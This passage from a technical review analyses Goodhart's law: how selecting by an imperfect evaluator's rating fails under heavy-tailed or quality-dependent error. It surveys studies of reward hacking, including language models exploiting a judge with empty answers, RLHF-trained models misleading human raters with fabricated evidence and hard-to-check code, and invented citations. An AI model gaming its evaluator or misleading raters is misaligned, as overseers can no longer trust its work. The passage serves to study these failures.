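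Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n, to which neither theorem directly applies. They drew quality from a normal distribution or from Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom, gave it a standard deviation of 2, and added independent error with a standard deviation of 1. They let n run from 1 to 65,536 and repeated each setting 100 times. With normal error, the winner's quality rose steadily with n. With lognormal error and Student-t error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, quality rose at first and then began to fall somewhere between n = 100 and n = 1,000 in five of the six combinations of quality and error distributions. They report a peak near 100,000 for the sixth, which is odd because the runs they describe stop at 65,536. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised quality noticeably above the average.

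In these simulations, quality accounted for most of the variance in approval, and the correlation between the two was about 0.9. Even so, once there were a few hundred candidates, selecting from more did harm.

### When quality is heavy-tailed too

The conclusion depends on p being greater than 1. An output that passes the threshold t through its own quality has a quality of at least about t. Even if only one selected output in a thousand is like this, it adds about t/1,000 to the average, which matters once t is in the thousands. For expected quality to fall back to the base average, such outputs must become rare faster than their quality grows, so the error's tail must be heavier than the tail of quality by more than a linear factor in t.

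Suppose the error X and the quality V have tails P(X > x) = x^(−3) and P(V > v) = v^(−3.5), both for values above 1. Average quality is 1.4 before selection. Among outputs rated above 10,000, about 1 in 100 owes its rating to quality, and these have an average quality of 14,000, so expected quality is about 140. Among those rated above a million, the share falls to 1 in 1,000 but expected quality rises to about 1,400. A funder who buys one proposal rated above a million will therefore almost certainly get an ordinary one, although the average quality across a hundred thousand such purchases would be extremely high.

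If the exponent for quality is 4.5 instead, one in a million winners at 10,000 is truly good, and these winners add only about 0.013 to the average. Selection then brings the average back to its base value, as in Theorem 5.

For power laws, then, selection ends at the base average only if the exponents differ by more than 1. A difference of scale is not enough. If both tails fall as x^(−3) but errors are typically twice as large as variations in quality, a very high rating comes from error eight times as often as from quality. One very high rating in nine still reflects real quality, and expected quality grows in proportion to t. Other heavy tails are more sensitive to scale. With tails like e^(−√x), halving the scale of quality makes P(V > t) / P(X > t) fall faster than any power of t, and selection ends at the base average.

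If quality has the heavier tail by the same kind of margin, V and X swap roles in Theorem 5. The expected error then returns to its ordinary average, and almost all of a very high rating comes from quality.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* discusses which human rating errors are acceptable when people use untrusted AI systems to write alignment research. If the value of the research is light-tailed, the errors must not be heavy-tailed. If the value is heavy-tailed, the errors may be heavy-tailed too, but not much more so. Since nobody knows which case holds, the post recommends aiming for light-tailed errors, which are safe in both.

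### Why independent error never makes selection worse than random

In all of these cases, the average quality of the selected proposals is at least the base average, because a better proposal needs a smaller error to reach any given rating. The proof covers every selection rule that favours higher ratings.

Let w(u) be the probability that the rule keeps an output rated u, and suppose that w never falls as u rises. For threshold selection, w is 0 below the bar and the same positive number above it. For best-of-n, w(u) is the probability that the other n − 1 candidates all score lower than u. An output of quality v then has probability

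g(v) = E[w(v + X)]

of being the one that the rule keeps. Since X has the same distribution for every v, raising v can only raise g(v).

Now take two independent outputs from the base distribution, with qualities V₁ and V₂. The better one has at least as high a value of g, so the product

(V₁ − V₂) · (g(V₁) − g(V₂))

is never negative, and neither is its average. Multiplying out, the average equals 2 · (E[V·g(V)] − E[V] · E[g(V)]). Therefore E[V·g(V)] ≥ E[V] · E[g(V)], and dividing by E[g(V)] gives

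E[V | kept] ≥ E[V]

The result is about the average quality of all the proposals the rule keeps, and it can fail for proposals with one particular rating. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reader rates 99% of proposals without error and overrates the rest by exactly 10 points. A proposal rated 8 is almost certainly one of the overrated ones, with a true quality of −2. But proposals rated 8 or higher average about 0.06, slightly above the base average of zero, because they include overrated proposals with true qualities such as −1, 0 and 2, which are rated 9, 10 and 12.

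### Correlation among the top scorers

For independent error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead study the correlation between approval and quality among the fraction α of outputs with the highest approval, as α shrinks. Their parameter ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality, so the correlation across all outputs is 1/√(1 + ε²).

| Theorem | Quality | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Expected quality as selection increases |
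|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 once the bar exceeds 1 | Levels off |
| 2 | Normal | Normal | Positive, falls to 0 very slowly | Keeps rising |
| 3 | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Power law | Negative, approaches 0 from below | Returns to 0.5 |
| 4 | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Power law, small ε, one particular bar | As low as −0.5 | Falls from that bar onwards |
| 5 | Power law | Power law | Approaches 1 if quality has the heavier tail, otherwise approaches 0 | Depends on the gap between the exponents |

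In the normal case, the correlation between score and quality falls slowly as selection becomes stricter. If it is 0.9 overall, it is about 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million. Finalists can still be excellent when this correlation is low, since expected quality keeps rising with stricter selection.

With power-law error, the correlation turns negative because larger errors overshoot by more. If the tail falls as x^(−a), an error that exceeds x does so by x/(a − 1) on average. Among proposals that clear a high bar, a poor one needed a bigger error than a good one, so it tends to land further above the bar. The top ratings therefore go disproportionately to the worse proposals. The effect is strongest in Theorem 4, where the bar is just high enough that even a perfect proposal needs more than the smallest possible error. The correlation there reaches −0.5 when the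 error's tail exponent is 3.

This is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law. Expected quality still never drops below 0.5, the expected quality of a random pick, and the correlation also returns to zero as α goes to 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the scale of the error in Theorems 1 and 3 as if √12 multiplied ε, but it should divide ε because a uniform variable on 0 to 1 has variance 1/12. With an overall correlation of 0.9 and exponential error, expected quality levels off at about 0.86, not the 0.55 given by the printed formula. The correction does not change the direction of either theorem's result.

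A larger problem is that Theorem 5 gives a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail, but the appendix proves this only when the exponents differ by more than 1. For a smaller gap, the same formula gives a positive correlation, and the appendix also shows that expected quality grows without limit. The sign therefore changes at exactly the gap where Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues begins to apply, and with that correction the two papers agree.

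El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. Since trouble starts when α is about as small as ε, they suggest that keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. By this rule, the smallest fraction to keep is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

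The rule fails when checked on its own example, with uniform quality, an overall correlation of 0.9 and an error tail that falls as x^(−2.5), the exponent El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots.

| Share kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Top 49% | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.51 |

The best share to keep is about 10%, and even keeping the top 1% is better than keeping the top 49%. The rule omits constants that matter here and has no basis for other distributions. With normal or exponential error, more selection never hurts. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang give quality a power-law tail as well, their plot shows the decline starting at about one output in 4 million, although ε is 1/256. A correlation of 0.9 still guarantees very little about the top 0.1%.

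### Does quality recover under lognormal error?

One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results appears to conflict with the theorems. They could not analyse uniform quality with lognormal error, so they computed it. For ε = 1/4, expected quality rose, fell, and then rose above its first peak as selection increased. They call this a double descent, after the machine-learning term for a model's error falling, rising and falling again. They warn that the calculation may be unreliable and leave a proof as an open question.

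The second rise can't last. The lognormal is subexponential and uniform quality has no tail, so expected quality must eventually return to 0.5 by Theorem 5 in Kwa and colleagues. It could still recover temporarily on the way, but the shape of the lognormal rules that out at high bars. With ε = 1/4, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang set it, the logarithm of the error's tail falls fastest at an error of about 2.4 and ever more slowly beyond that. Once the bar is above 3.4, even an output of quality 1 needs an error above 2.4 to clear it, so each further increase in the bar weakens the advantage of good outputs and lowers expected quality.

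Rounding is the most likely cause of the second rise. The program computed the tail probability as ½ − ½ · erf(z), where erf is the error function used to write normal probabilities. In double-precision arithmetic, this subtraction can't resolve a result much below 10^(−16), and it returns exactly zero for large enough errors. As the bar rises, mediocre outputs are the first to need an error that large, so the program gives them zero probability of clearing the bar. Only outputs with quality near 1 still have a nonzero computed probability, so the computed average climbs towards 1.

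Rounding would also explain their result at ε = 1/16, where the rise in quality only slowed before becoming rapid again. When the error is that narrow, the computed tail becomes zero before the point where the true decline starts. They repeated the calculation with quality restricted to a grid of values and got similar curves, but that check would not reveal the fault if it used the same tail formula.

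With the rounding problem removed, expected quality for ε = 1/4 peaks at about 0.85. It is still about 0.78 at a bar of 10, which roughly one output in 10^20 clears, and it falls to 0.57 only at a bar of 100, which about one in 10^82 clears. No one will ever run a search that large, so a lognormal error this narrow is harmless in practice even though it is heavy-tailed. The Student-t error in the earlier table is also heavy-tailed, but with that error, searching through 5,000 proposals was enough to lose most of the benefit.

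## When the error depends on how good the output is

Real evaluators rarely make the same mistakes on good work as on bad. For example, a reader may judge strong proposals accurately but occasionally overrate a weak one. When error is independent of quality, choosing the most approved output can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to score above any threshold. This also holds for some errors that depend on quality, such as those of a reader who gives every proposal only part of the credit it deserves. But if worse outputs are more likely to score above a high threshold, selection can do worse on average than a random pick, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

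### A more accurate evaluator that does worse

In the discussion beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Drake Thomas expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions than independence. One candidate was that light-tailed error at each level of quality might be enough to keep selection useful. Kwa and colleagues refute that idea with a counterexample in a footnote. True quality is standard normal, and the evaluator's error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. So the evaluator is unbiased, its errors are light-tailed, and it judges the best and worst outputs perfectly.

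Outputs with very high ratings almost never deserve them. An output must be 10 standard deviations above average to deserve a rating of 10, but an ordinary output can get the same rating from an error of only about 5 standard deviations. Nearly every output rated 10 therefore has a quality between −1 and 1.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0, the base average, but it is 1. Among outputs with noisy ratings, a better output needs a smaller error to reach the same rating. When the error is normal with variance 4, a rating of t multiplies the weight of quality v by roughly e^(vt/4). As t grows, nearly all the selected outputs therefore have quality close to 1, the top of the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues' main point still holds, because expected quality stays bounded however hard the funder searches. If the same error applied to all outputs, expected quality would grow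 without limit.

| Rating | Expected quality if all ratings are noisy | Expected quality if only ratings of ordinary outputs are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.96 |

The evaluator in the last column makes fewer errors but gives worse results. Thomas Kwa concluded that success with light-tailed error can be fragile. It depends on the evaluator overrating excellent outputs as readily as mediocre ones, which few people would think to require.

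### Putting the noise on bad outputs

A small change to the example makes selection harmful. Suppose the ratings are noisy when quality lies between −3 and −2, and exact everywhere else. This could describe a reader who judges nearly all proposals correctly but is erratic about one kind of bad proposal, such as those that rest on a subtle false premise. The reader sometimes misses the flaw and loves the proposal, and sometimes overreacts to the flaw. About 2% of proposals are of this kind, and the correlation between approval and quality across all proposals is 0.96.

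| Bar | Share of proposals that clear it | Share of those with quality between −3 and −2 | Average quality of those that clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 1.5% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1 in 700 | 6% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 37% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 300,000 | 91% | −1.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 2.6 million | 99.7% | −2.2 |

As the bar rises further, average quality settles at −2, worse than about 98% of the base distribution. A funder who picked at random would expect 0. Selection works well up to about the top 1 in 700, then fails within a few more steps, even though the error has a normal tail and averages zero at every level of quality.

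Ranking by posterior mean would still protect a funder who knew exactly how the reader errs. That funder would pass over the highest ratings, fund a proposal rated about 3.6 and expect a quality of about 3.1. Bayes' rule still works when the error depends on quality, but the funder needs the distribution of the error at each level of quality. Learning that distribution requires knowing the true quality of many proposals, including the rare bad ones.

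One guarantee holds whatever the dependence. If an output clears a bar of t but has a quality of t − s or less, the evaluator must have overrated it by at least s. So among the outputs that clear the bar, the share that are this bad is at most

P(X ≥ s) / P(U ≥ t)

In the example, at a bar of 3, the formula limits the share of proposals with quality −2 or lower to 9%, and the true share is 6%. At a bar of 5, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Selection is safe as long as large overratings are much rarer than the approvals the funder is selecting. An evaluator that never overrates anything by more than B is safe at any bar t, since everything that clears the bar has quality of at least t − B.

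### When quality and error are jointly normal

Majka and El-Mhamdi examine dependence directly. Their light-tailed case takes quality G and error ξ to be jointly normal with mean zero, so that approval is M = G + ξ. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. For a high bar m, they show that

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of quality and approval, and the denominator is the variance of approval. When c = 0, the fraction is the reliability of the score, as in the independent case.

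They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's law when both tails are light. Expected quality still grows without limit while its correlation with approval among top scorers goes to zero. However, they assume that quality varies more than error (a > b). The covariance c cannot exceed √(ab) in size, so under this assumption it is smaller in size than a, and a + c is positive.

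Without the assumption, the sign can flip. Take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The fraction is −0.5/2, or −0.25, so expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the bar. Approval has the same standard deviation, 1.41, as in the earlier example of a funder who picks the best-rated of 1,000 proposals, so the top rating is again about 4.6. The winner's expected quality is about −1.1, compared with 2.3 in that example.

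Swapping the two variances, so that a = 4 and b = 1, gives a fraction of 1.25. The top-rated proposals are better on average than their ratings, because this reader marks good work down and bad work up without reversing the order. A negative covariance therefore helps when quality varies more than error and hurts when quality varies less.

The harmful case should be easy to notice, though. For jointly normal variables, the average error on an output of quality v is (c/a)·v, which here is −1.5v. Each extra point of quality therefore lowers the average rating by half a point, and the correlation between approval and quality across the base distribution is −0.35. A test on a few hundred ordinary proposals of known quality would show that the reader prefers bad ones. The previous example, with noise on bad proposals, is more worrying because quality varies much more than error (1 against 0.09)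 and ratings of ordinary proposals look excellent. It falls outside Majka and El-Mhamdi's result only because quality and error are not jointly normal.

### Errors that spread out as quality falls

Their heavy-tailed case gives worse outputs larger errors. Quality has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible output has quality 0. For an output of quality v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

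P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · ((x/η)^k − 1)), for x above η

where η is the smallest possible error and k is a number above 1 that sets the shape. (Majka and El-Mhamdi write the shape as b, which equals k + 1.) At any fixed quality above zero, this tail falls faster than an exponential, so the error is light-tailed. But as v approaches zero it falls more and more slowly, and over the whole distribution the chance of an error above x is (η/x)^k, a power law. The evaluator is heavy-tailed overall only because of its errors on nearly worthless outputs.

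A very large error is therefore strong evidence of very low quality. The expected quality of outputs that score above m is approximately (η/m)^k, which falls to 0, the worst possible value, as m grows. If the power-law error were independent of quality, expected quality would return to the average of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that quality falls faster as the bar rises when the error has a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a bar of 100, expected quality is about one ten-thousandth when k = 2 and one millionth when k = 3. But the share of outputs that clear the bar also falls, from one in ten thousand to one in a million. In the limit, the top fraction α has an expected quality of about α for any k, so the lighter tail looks worse only because fewer outputs clear a bar of 100.

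They add a fourth class, no Goodhart effect, to the strong, weak and benign outcomes. In this class, approval stays correlated with quality and expected quality reaches its maximum. The exponential case is strong by their definition because quality falls to its minimum. The proposals with a false premise fit the scheme badly. Their expected quality ends near −2, but normally distributed quality has no minimum, so the formal definition labels this "weak", the same as a search that levels off at a good result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead call the effect strong when approval and quality are negatively correlated among top scorers. By that test, the same example is strong at a bar of 4, because the bad proposals that clear the bar exceed it by about 0.55 on average and the good ones by only 0.23.

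El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 shows that the result can be arbitrarily bad. In the theorem, quality is the negative of an exponential variable, so the best possible output has quality 0 and the average is −1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so testing the evaluator's bias or typical accuracy would reveal no problem with how it treats bad outputs. Only the tail of the error changes with quality. For an output of quality v, it follows a power law with exponent 3 + 1/(1 − v), which is 4 for the best outputs and approaches 3 as quality falls.

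Very bad outputs are exponentially rare, but their errors have a slightly heavier tail, so they are overrepresented among outputs with large enough errors. At a bar of m, these two effects balance at a quality of roughly 1 − √(ln m), which goes to minus infinity extremely slowly as m grows. With an error variance of 1, expected quality falls only to about −3.5 at a bar of a million, and about one output in 10^21 clears that bar. The erratic reader of flawed proposals does much more harm in any search that someone could actually run, although the loss in that example is bounded.

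El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, in a passage they call somewhat speculative, that real errors may often depend on quality in a similar way. A score usually has a limited range, but the harm an output can do may be unlimited. If a proposal can be rated at most 100, an error of 10,000 requires a true quality of −9,900 or lower. The upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of quality, and the danger depends more on how bad outcomes can get than on the choice of measure.

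### Extremal Goodhart

In these examples, approval means something different at the top of the scale than in the middle, which is extremal Goodhart. This was the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's main objection to Thomas and Kwa's model. She argued that people choose a measure because it works in an ordinary domain, and that elsewhere it may be unrelated to quality or even opposed to it. A smart expert who reads an ordinary alignment proposal will usually judge it well, but if the proposal contains superhumanly skilled manipulation, the expert's opinion stops being a reliable guide to its quality. Kosoy did not expect the resulting errors to behave at all like independent random noise. She also thought the model of optimization was too simple, because a real optimizer learns an approximation of the score and optimizes that, which may add another source of error.

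Thomas and Kwa had conceded much of this in answers to other readers. They considered extremal Goodhart more important overall, but others had already formalised it, and they found it more interesting that selection can fail even when error and quality are independent. They also could not find a simple assumption about dependence that would produce unlimited harm. Their practical advice was to have either light-tailed errors or a reason to think that dependence works in one's favour. Another reader objected that this then reduces to the second condition alone. The objection seems right about the reassuring theorems, since light tails give no protection if the evaluator's errors cluster on bad outputs. It does less to weaken the warning about heavy tails, because dependence could make selection work with a heavy-tailed evaluator only if the largest overratings fell mainly on good outputs,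 and someone would have to give a reason to expect that.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case in which the dependence comes from a modelling mistake. A recommendation algorithm offers a user 100 items in turn and adjusts each one according to whether the user wants more or less of some quality. The user's taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The developer's measure of satisfaction allows for this drift but greatly underestimates it. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the measure correlates with true satisfaction at 0.8. The best algorithm has a true score of 56,539, but the one the measure ranks highest has a true score of 986.

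Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive extremal Goodhart from scarce resources, without random error. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. Each attribute uses resources, so once resources run out, increasing one means reducing another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps optimizing for it.

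Their example is a system that ranks content for users. The person values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The developers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, so the system maximises those. Suppose it starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6.4, a total value of 18.8. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, total value first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the others at zero. The system's objective rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1. Here approval is revenue plus engagement, and the error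 is minus the sum of the two neglected attributes, so the error rises as the system reduces them.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. The first condition is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. This roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to guarantee this. The second condition is that some neglected attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, some state in the set scores highest on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can still reduce the neglected attribute and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its objective counts. This raises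 its score, so the new state must be outside the set. A robot that keeps improving its score therefore eventually leaves the set, and the person falls below the chosen level.

A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post found this unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because in reality people can often improve one thing they value without harming another. The model allows such gains until the resources run out. The theorem describes what happens after that, so it is a poor guide to mild optimization and a better one to optimization taken to its limit.

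The same paper gives two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot leaves every neglected attribute exactly as it was, gains on its objective are real gains, but the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective, each time naming the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Small steps by the robot then improve the outcome, provided that it wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the person updates the objective. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.

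*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting how many bits of information the objective carries about what people want. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the objective causes a catastrophe, and the outcome is worse than if it had acted on no information. But for any number of bits above zero, some objective lets an agent of sufficiently limited capability improve on the present. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a useful objective exists, but not that a given objective is useful.

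In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. The gap between a training objective and its developers' intent can grow along any dimension the objective leaves out, so they think its tail is unlikely to be thinner than that of the goal. They conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, though they acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their argument also relies too much on tails. When error is independent of quality, a heavy tail alone brings results back to the base average and no lower. Harm requires the largest errors to fall on bad outputs, and leaving out dimensions causes that only where the neglected things get worse as the score improves, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Their point about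 the breaking point is stronger. In the example with noise on bad proposals, selection improves results up to the top 1 in 700, and a funder could not tell from the ratings to stop there.

Dependence between error and quality may also explain why optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, as Gao and colleagues found. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and light-tailed independent error should not cause such a decline. They think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because the features that raise a flawed reward model's score may be ones that people dislike. They also allow that better search might uncover heavy tails in the models they tested, or that the reward models in the earlier experiment might have had heavier-tailed errors. A fall in quality alone does not show dependence, since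 heavy-tailed independent error can also cause one. But when outputs are selected by score, only dependent error can take quality below its starting level.

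## When the producer searches for the evaluator's mistakes

In most of the models so far, the source of the outputs had no information about the evaluator. The base distribution fixed the share of misleading proposals, so the funder could encounter more of them only by drawing more proposals. A producer that learns which proposals the reader overrates can write more of them. How common these proposals are in the base distribution then affects little beyond how long the producer takes to find one.

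### A flaw in one output in a million

Suppose quality and ordinary error are independent and standard normal, and one output in a million has a feature that makes the reader rate it exactly 10, whatever its quality. A funder draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating.

| Outputs drawn | Chance of meeting the flaw | Best ordinary approval | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
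| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 63% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 7.5 | about 0 |

Expected quality peaks at about 2.8, near 50,000 draws, and then falls to the base average. The flaw cannot lift a rating above 10, so the error has no heavy tail. But an ordinary output gets a rating above 10 only about once in 1.3 trillion draws. Between a few million draws and nearly a trillion, the funder gets an output with a very high rating but ordinary quality, as the theorems predict for heavy-tailed error.

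A test on ordinary outputs would almost certainly miss the flaw. The flaw adds about 0.0001 to an approval variance of 2, so the correlation between approval and quality stays at 0.71. A tester would have to check about 3 million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one affected by the flaw. For a funder who reads several hundred proposals and picks the best, the flaw hardly matters.

### Training after the first reward

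Suppose that developers train the producer in rounds of 1,000 outputs, and that flawed outputs become twice as common after each round that contains one. On average, the first flawed output takes 1,000 rounds, the next about 500 and the one after that about 250. After roughly 2,000 rounds, one output in a thousand is flawed, and about ten rounds later, half of all outputs are. Those 2,000 rounds produce 2 million outputs, and blind sampling of that many would have turned up about two flawed ones.

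The speed of learning matters less than the starting rate. If each success made flawed outputs ten times as common, they would still need about 1,100 rounds to take over, nearly all of them before the first success. Before that success, the developers could not detect the problem from the average rating.

The penalised training described earlier produces the same result. At its optimum, flawed outputs make up less than 1% of the total when β is 1 and about 90% when β is 0.5.

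Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran an experiment close to this model. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and another language model, the judge, graded its answers. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution. They defined 14 kinds of empty answer and measured how often the small model produced each kind before training and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in a training step to get what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded empty answers of that kind per step.

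Empty answers were very rare at first, about 1 in 9,200, so the experimenters raised the rate by mixing them into an earlier stage of training. The policy then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of empty answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in 6 of these runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in 2. Takeover happened after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for that kind of answer, and sooner in proportion to exposure. A single lucky reward was therefore far from enough at their learning rate, but the dependence on the starting rate matches the model.

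In two repeat runs of 300 steps, Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning kind by rule, and a different kind took over only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Without the artificial seeding, no kind took over. That null result is weak evidence about longer training, because at the natural rate, even if the judge accepted every empty answer, a run would need about 8,400 steps to collect 234 rewards, unless reinforcement sped this up. The evidence also comes from only one small policy and from flaws that the experimenters already knew about.

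### Adversarial Goodhart

Neither the model nor the experiment requires the producer to have its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant consider producers that do, and distinguish those that only know how the evaluator will choose from those that the evaluator pays.

In their model of an unpaid producer, which they name after Campbell's law, the evaluator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the evaluator's goal and X is the error. The producer has its own goal G_A and selects first, on the product M_A = G_A · X. A simplified version shows why the product works. Suppose half of all proposals would buy equipment from a supplier the producer favours. Suppose also that the reader overrates half of all proposals by one point and underrates the rest by one point, independently of the supplier. The producer submits only the overrated proposals that use the supplier and the underrated ones that don't.

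Half of the submissions still use the supplier, so the producer has gained nothing yet. The reader then funds every proposal rated 2 or higher. If quality is standard normal, 16% of the overrated proposals and 0.13% of the underrated ones reach that bar, so the reader's selection alone raises the share that use the supplier from 50% of submissions to 99% of funded proposals.

In this version, the funded proposals are as good as they would have been anyway. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, X is normal, and filtering on the product favours large errors in both directions. The ratings of the remaining proposals are then less reliable, and the funder also gets worse proposals.

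Payment changes the producer's goal to G_A + M_R, its old goal plus the evaluator's measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect. In the normal form, the producer finds and changes something that affects the measure but that the evaluator had ignored or assumed was constant. In the non-causal form, the producer only selects, but its strong selection on the measure worsens the regressional and extremal effects. Training a language model on human approval resembles payment. Raters respond to confident, fluent argument, so a developer who rewards their approval unintentionally rewards fluency too.

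### Dividing effort between quality and exploitation

A paid producer that can raise its rating by doing better work or by exploiting the reader will do whichever pays more at the margin. Suppose it has T hours, spends a of them on the work and e on exploitation, and gets diminishing returns from both:

U = k · ln(1 + a) + m · ln(1 + e), with a + e = T

Here k measures how much approval good work earns and m how much exploitation earns. The last hour of honest work adds about k/(1 + T) to approval, and the first hour of exploitation adds about m. The producer therefore starts to exploit the reader when

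k/(1 + T) < m

Beyond that point, the producer spends (T + 2) · m/(k + m) − 1 hours on exploitation, or all T hours if the formula gives more than T. In the table, m is 2 and true quality is in the same units.

| Case | Hours on exploitation | True quality | Quality with no exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task (k = 10), 4 hours | 0 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary task (k = 10), 10 hours | 1 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
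| Hard task (k = 1), 4 hours | 3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary task, 4 hours, reader credits a tenth of quality | 3 | 6.9 | 16.1 |

A producer can start exploiting the reader's mistakes because it has more time, even though the reader is no easier to fool. A test with a weaker producer would have found honest work. The loss is largest in the last row, where the producer could do good work but the reader can hardly recognise it. In that case, improving the reader's ability to recognise quality helps as much as removing a flaw.

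The model is crude because it treats work and exploitation as separate activities, although some things, such as clear writing, belong to both. It predicts more exploitation on harder tasks, and the evidence for this is mixed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarises an experiment by Ren and colleagues on language models that reach correct answers to science questions by invalid shortcuts. The share of such answers rose from 2.2% on easy questions to 28.3% on medium ones and 37.4% on hard ones, and weaker models took more shortcuts. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, but this was partly because their training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. An accepted empty answer therefore counted for about 2.6 times as much where few others earned a reward.

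Naboulsi's own experiment went the other way. It put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, some before and some after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but lowered it in the untrained ones, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. But Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that training would raise the rate most where inventing a citation was most tempting. This did not happen, even with three more models. Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven", since models that were only following the instruction to cite something would behave the same way.

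### Models that became more convincing

In the best-known experiment with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small language models with 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of arguments about questions like these and the other to general human preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because human evaluators in a pilot tended to write a few simple tests.

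They then paid people to judge 250 questions per task, without telling them whether each answer came from before or after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program.

| Task | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
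| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. But the programs were tangled and hard to follow, and even the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. On the stories, the trained model made up more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

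In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the training code. It cut each story so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer, and it gave the reward models none of the story. When they repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer model and some reasoning before each answer, accuracy rose with the reward, to about 70%. Wen and colleagues replied that such truncation is common in practice, and that hiding the story imitated human judges who have no time to check a long text.

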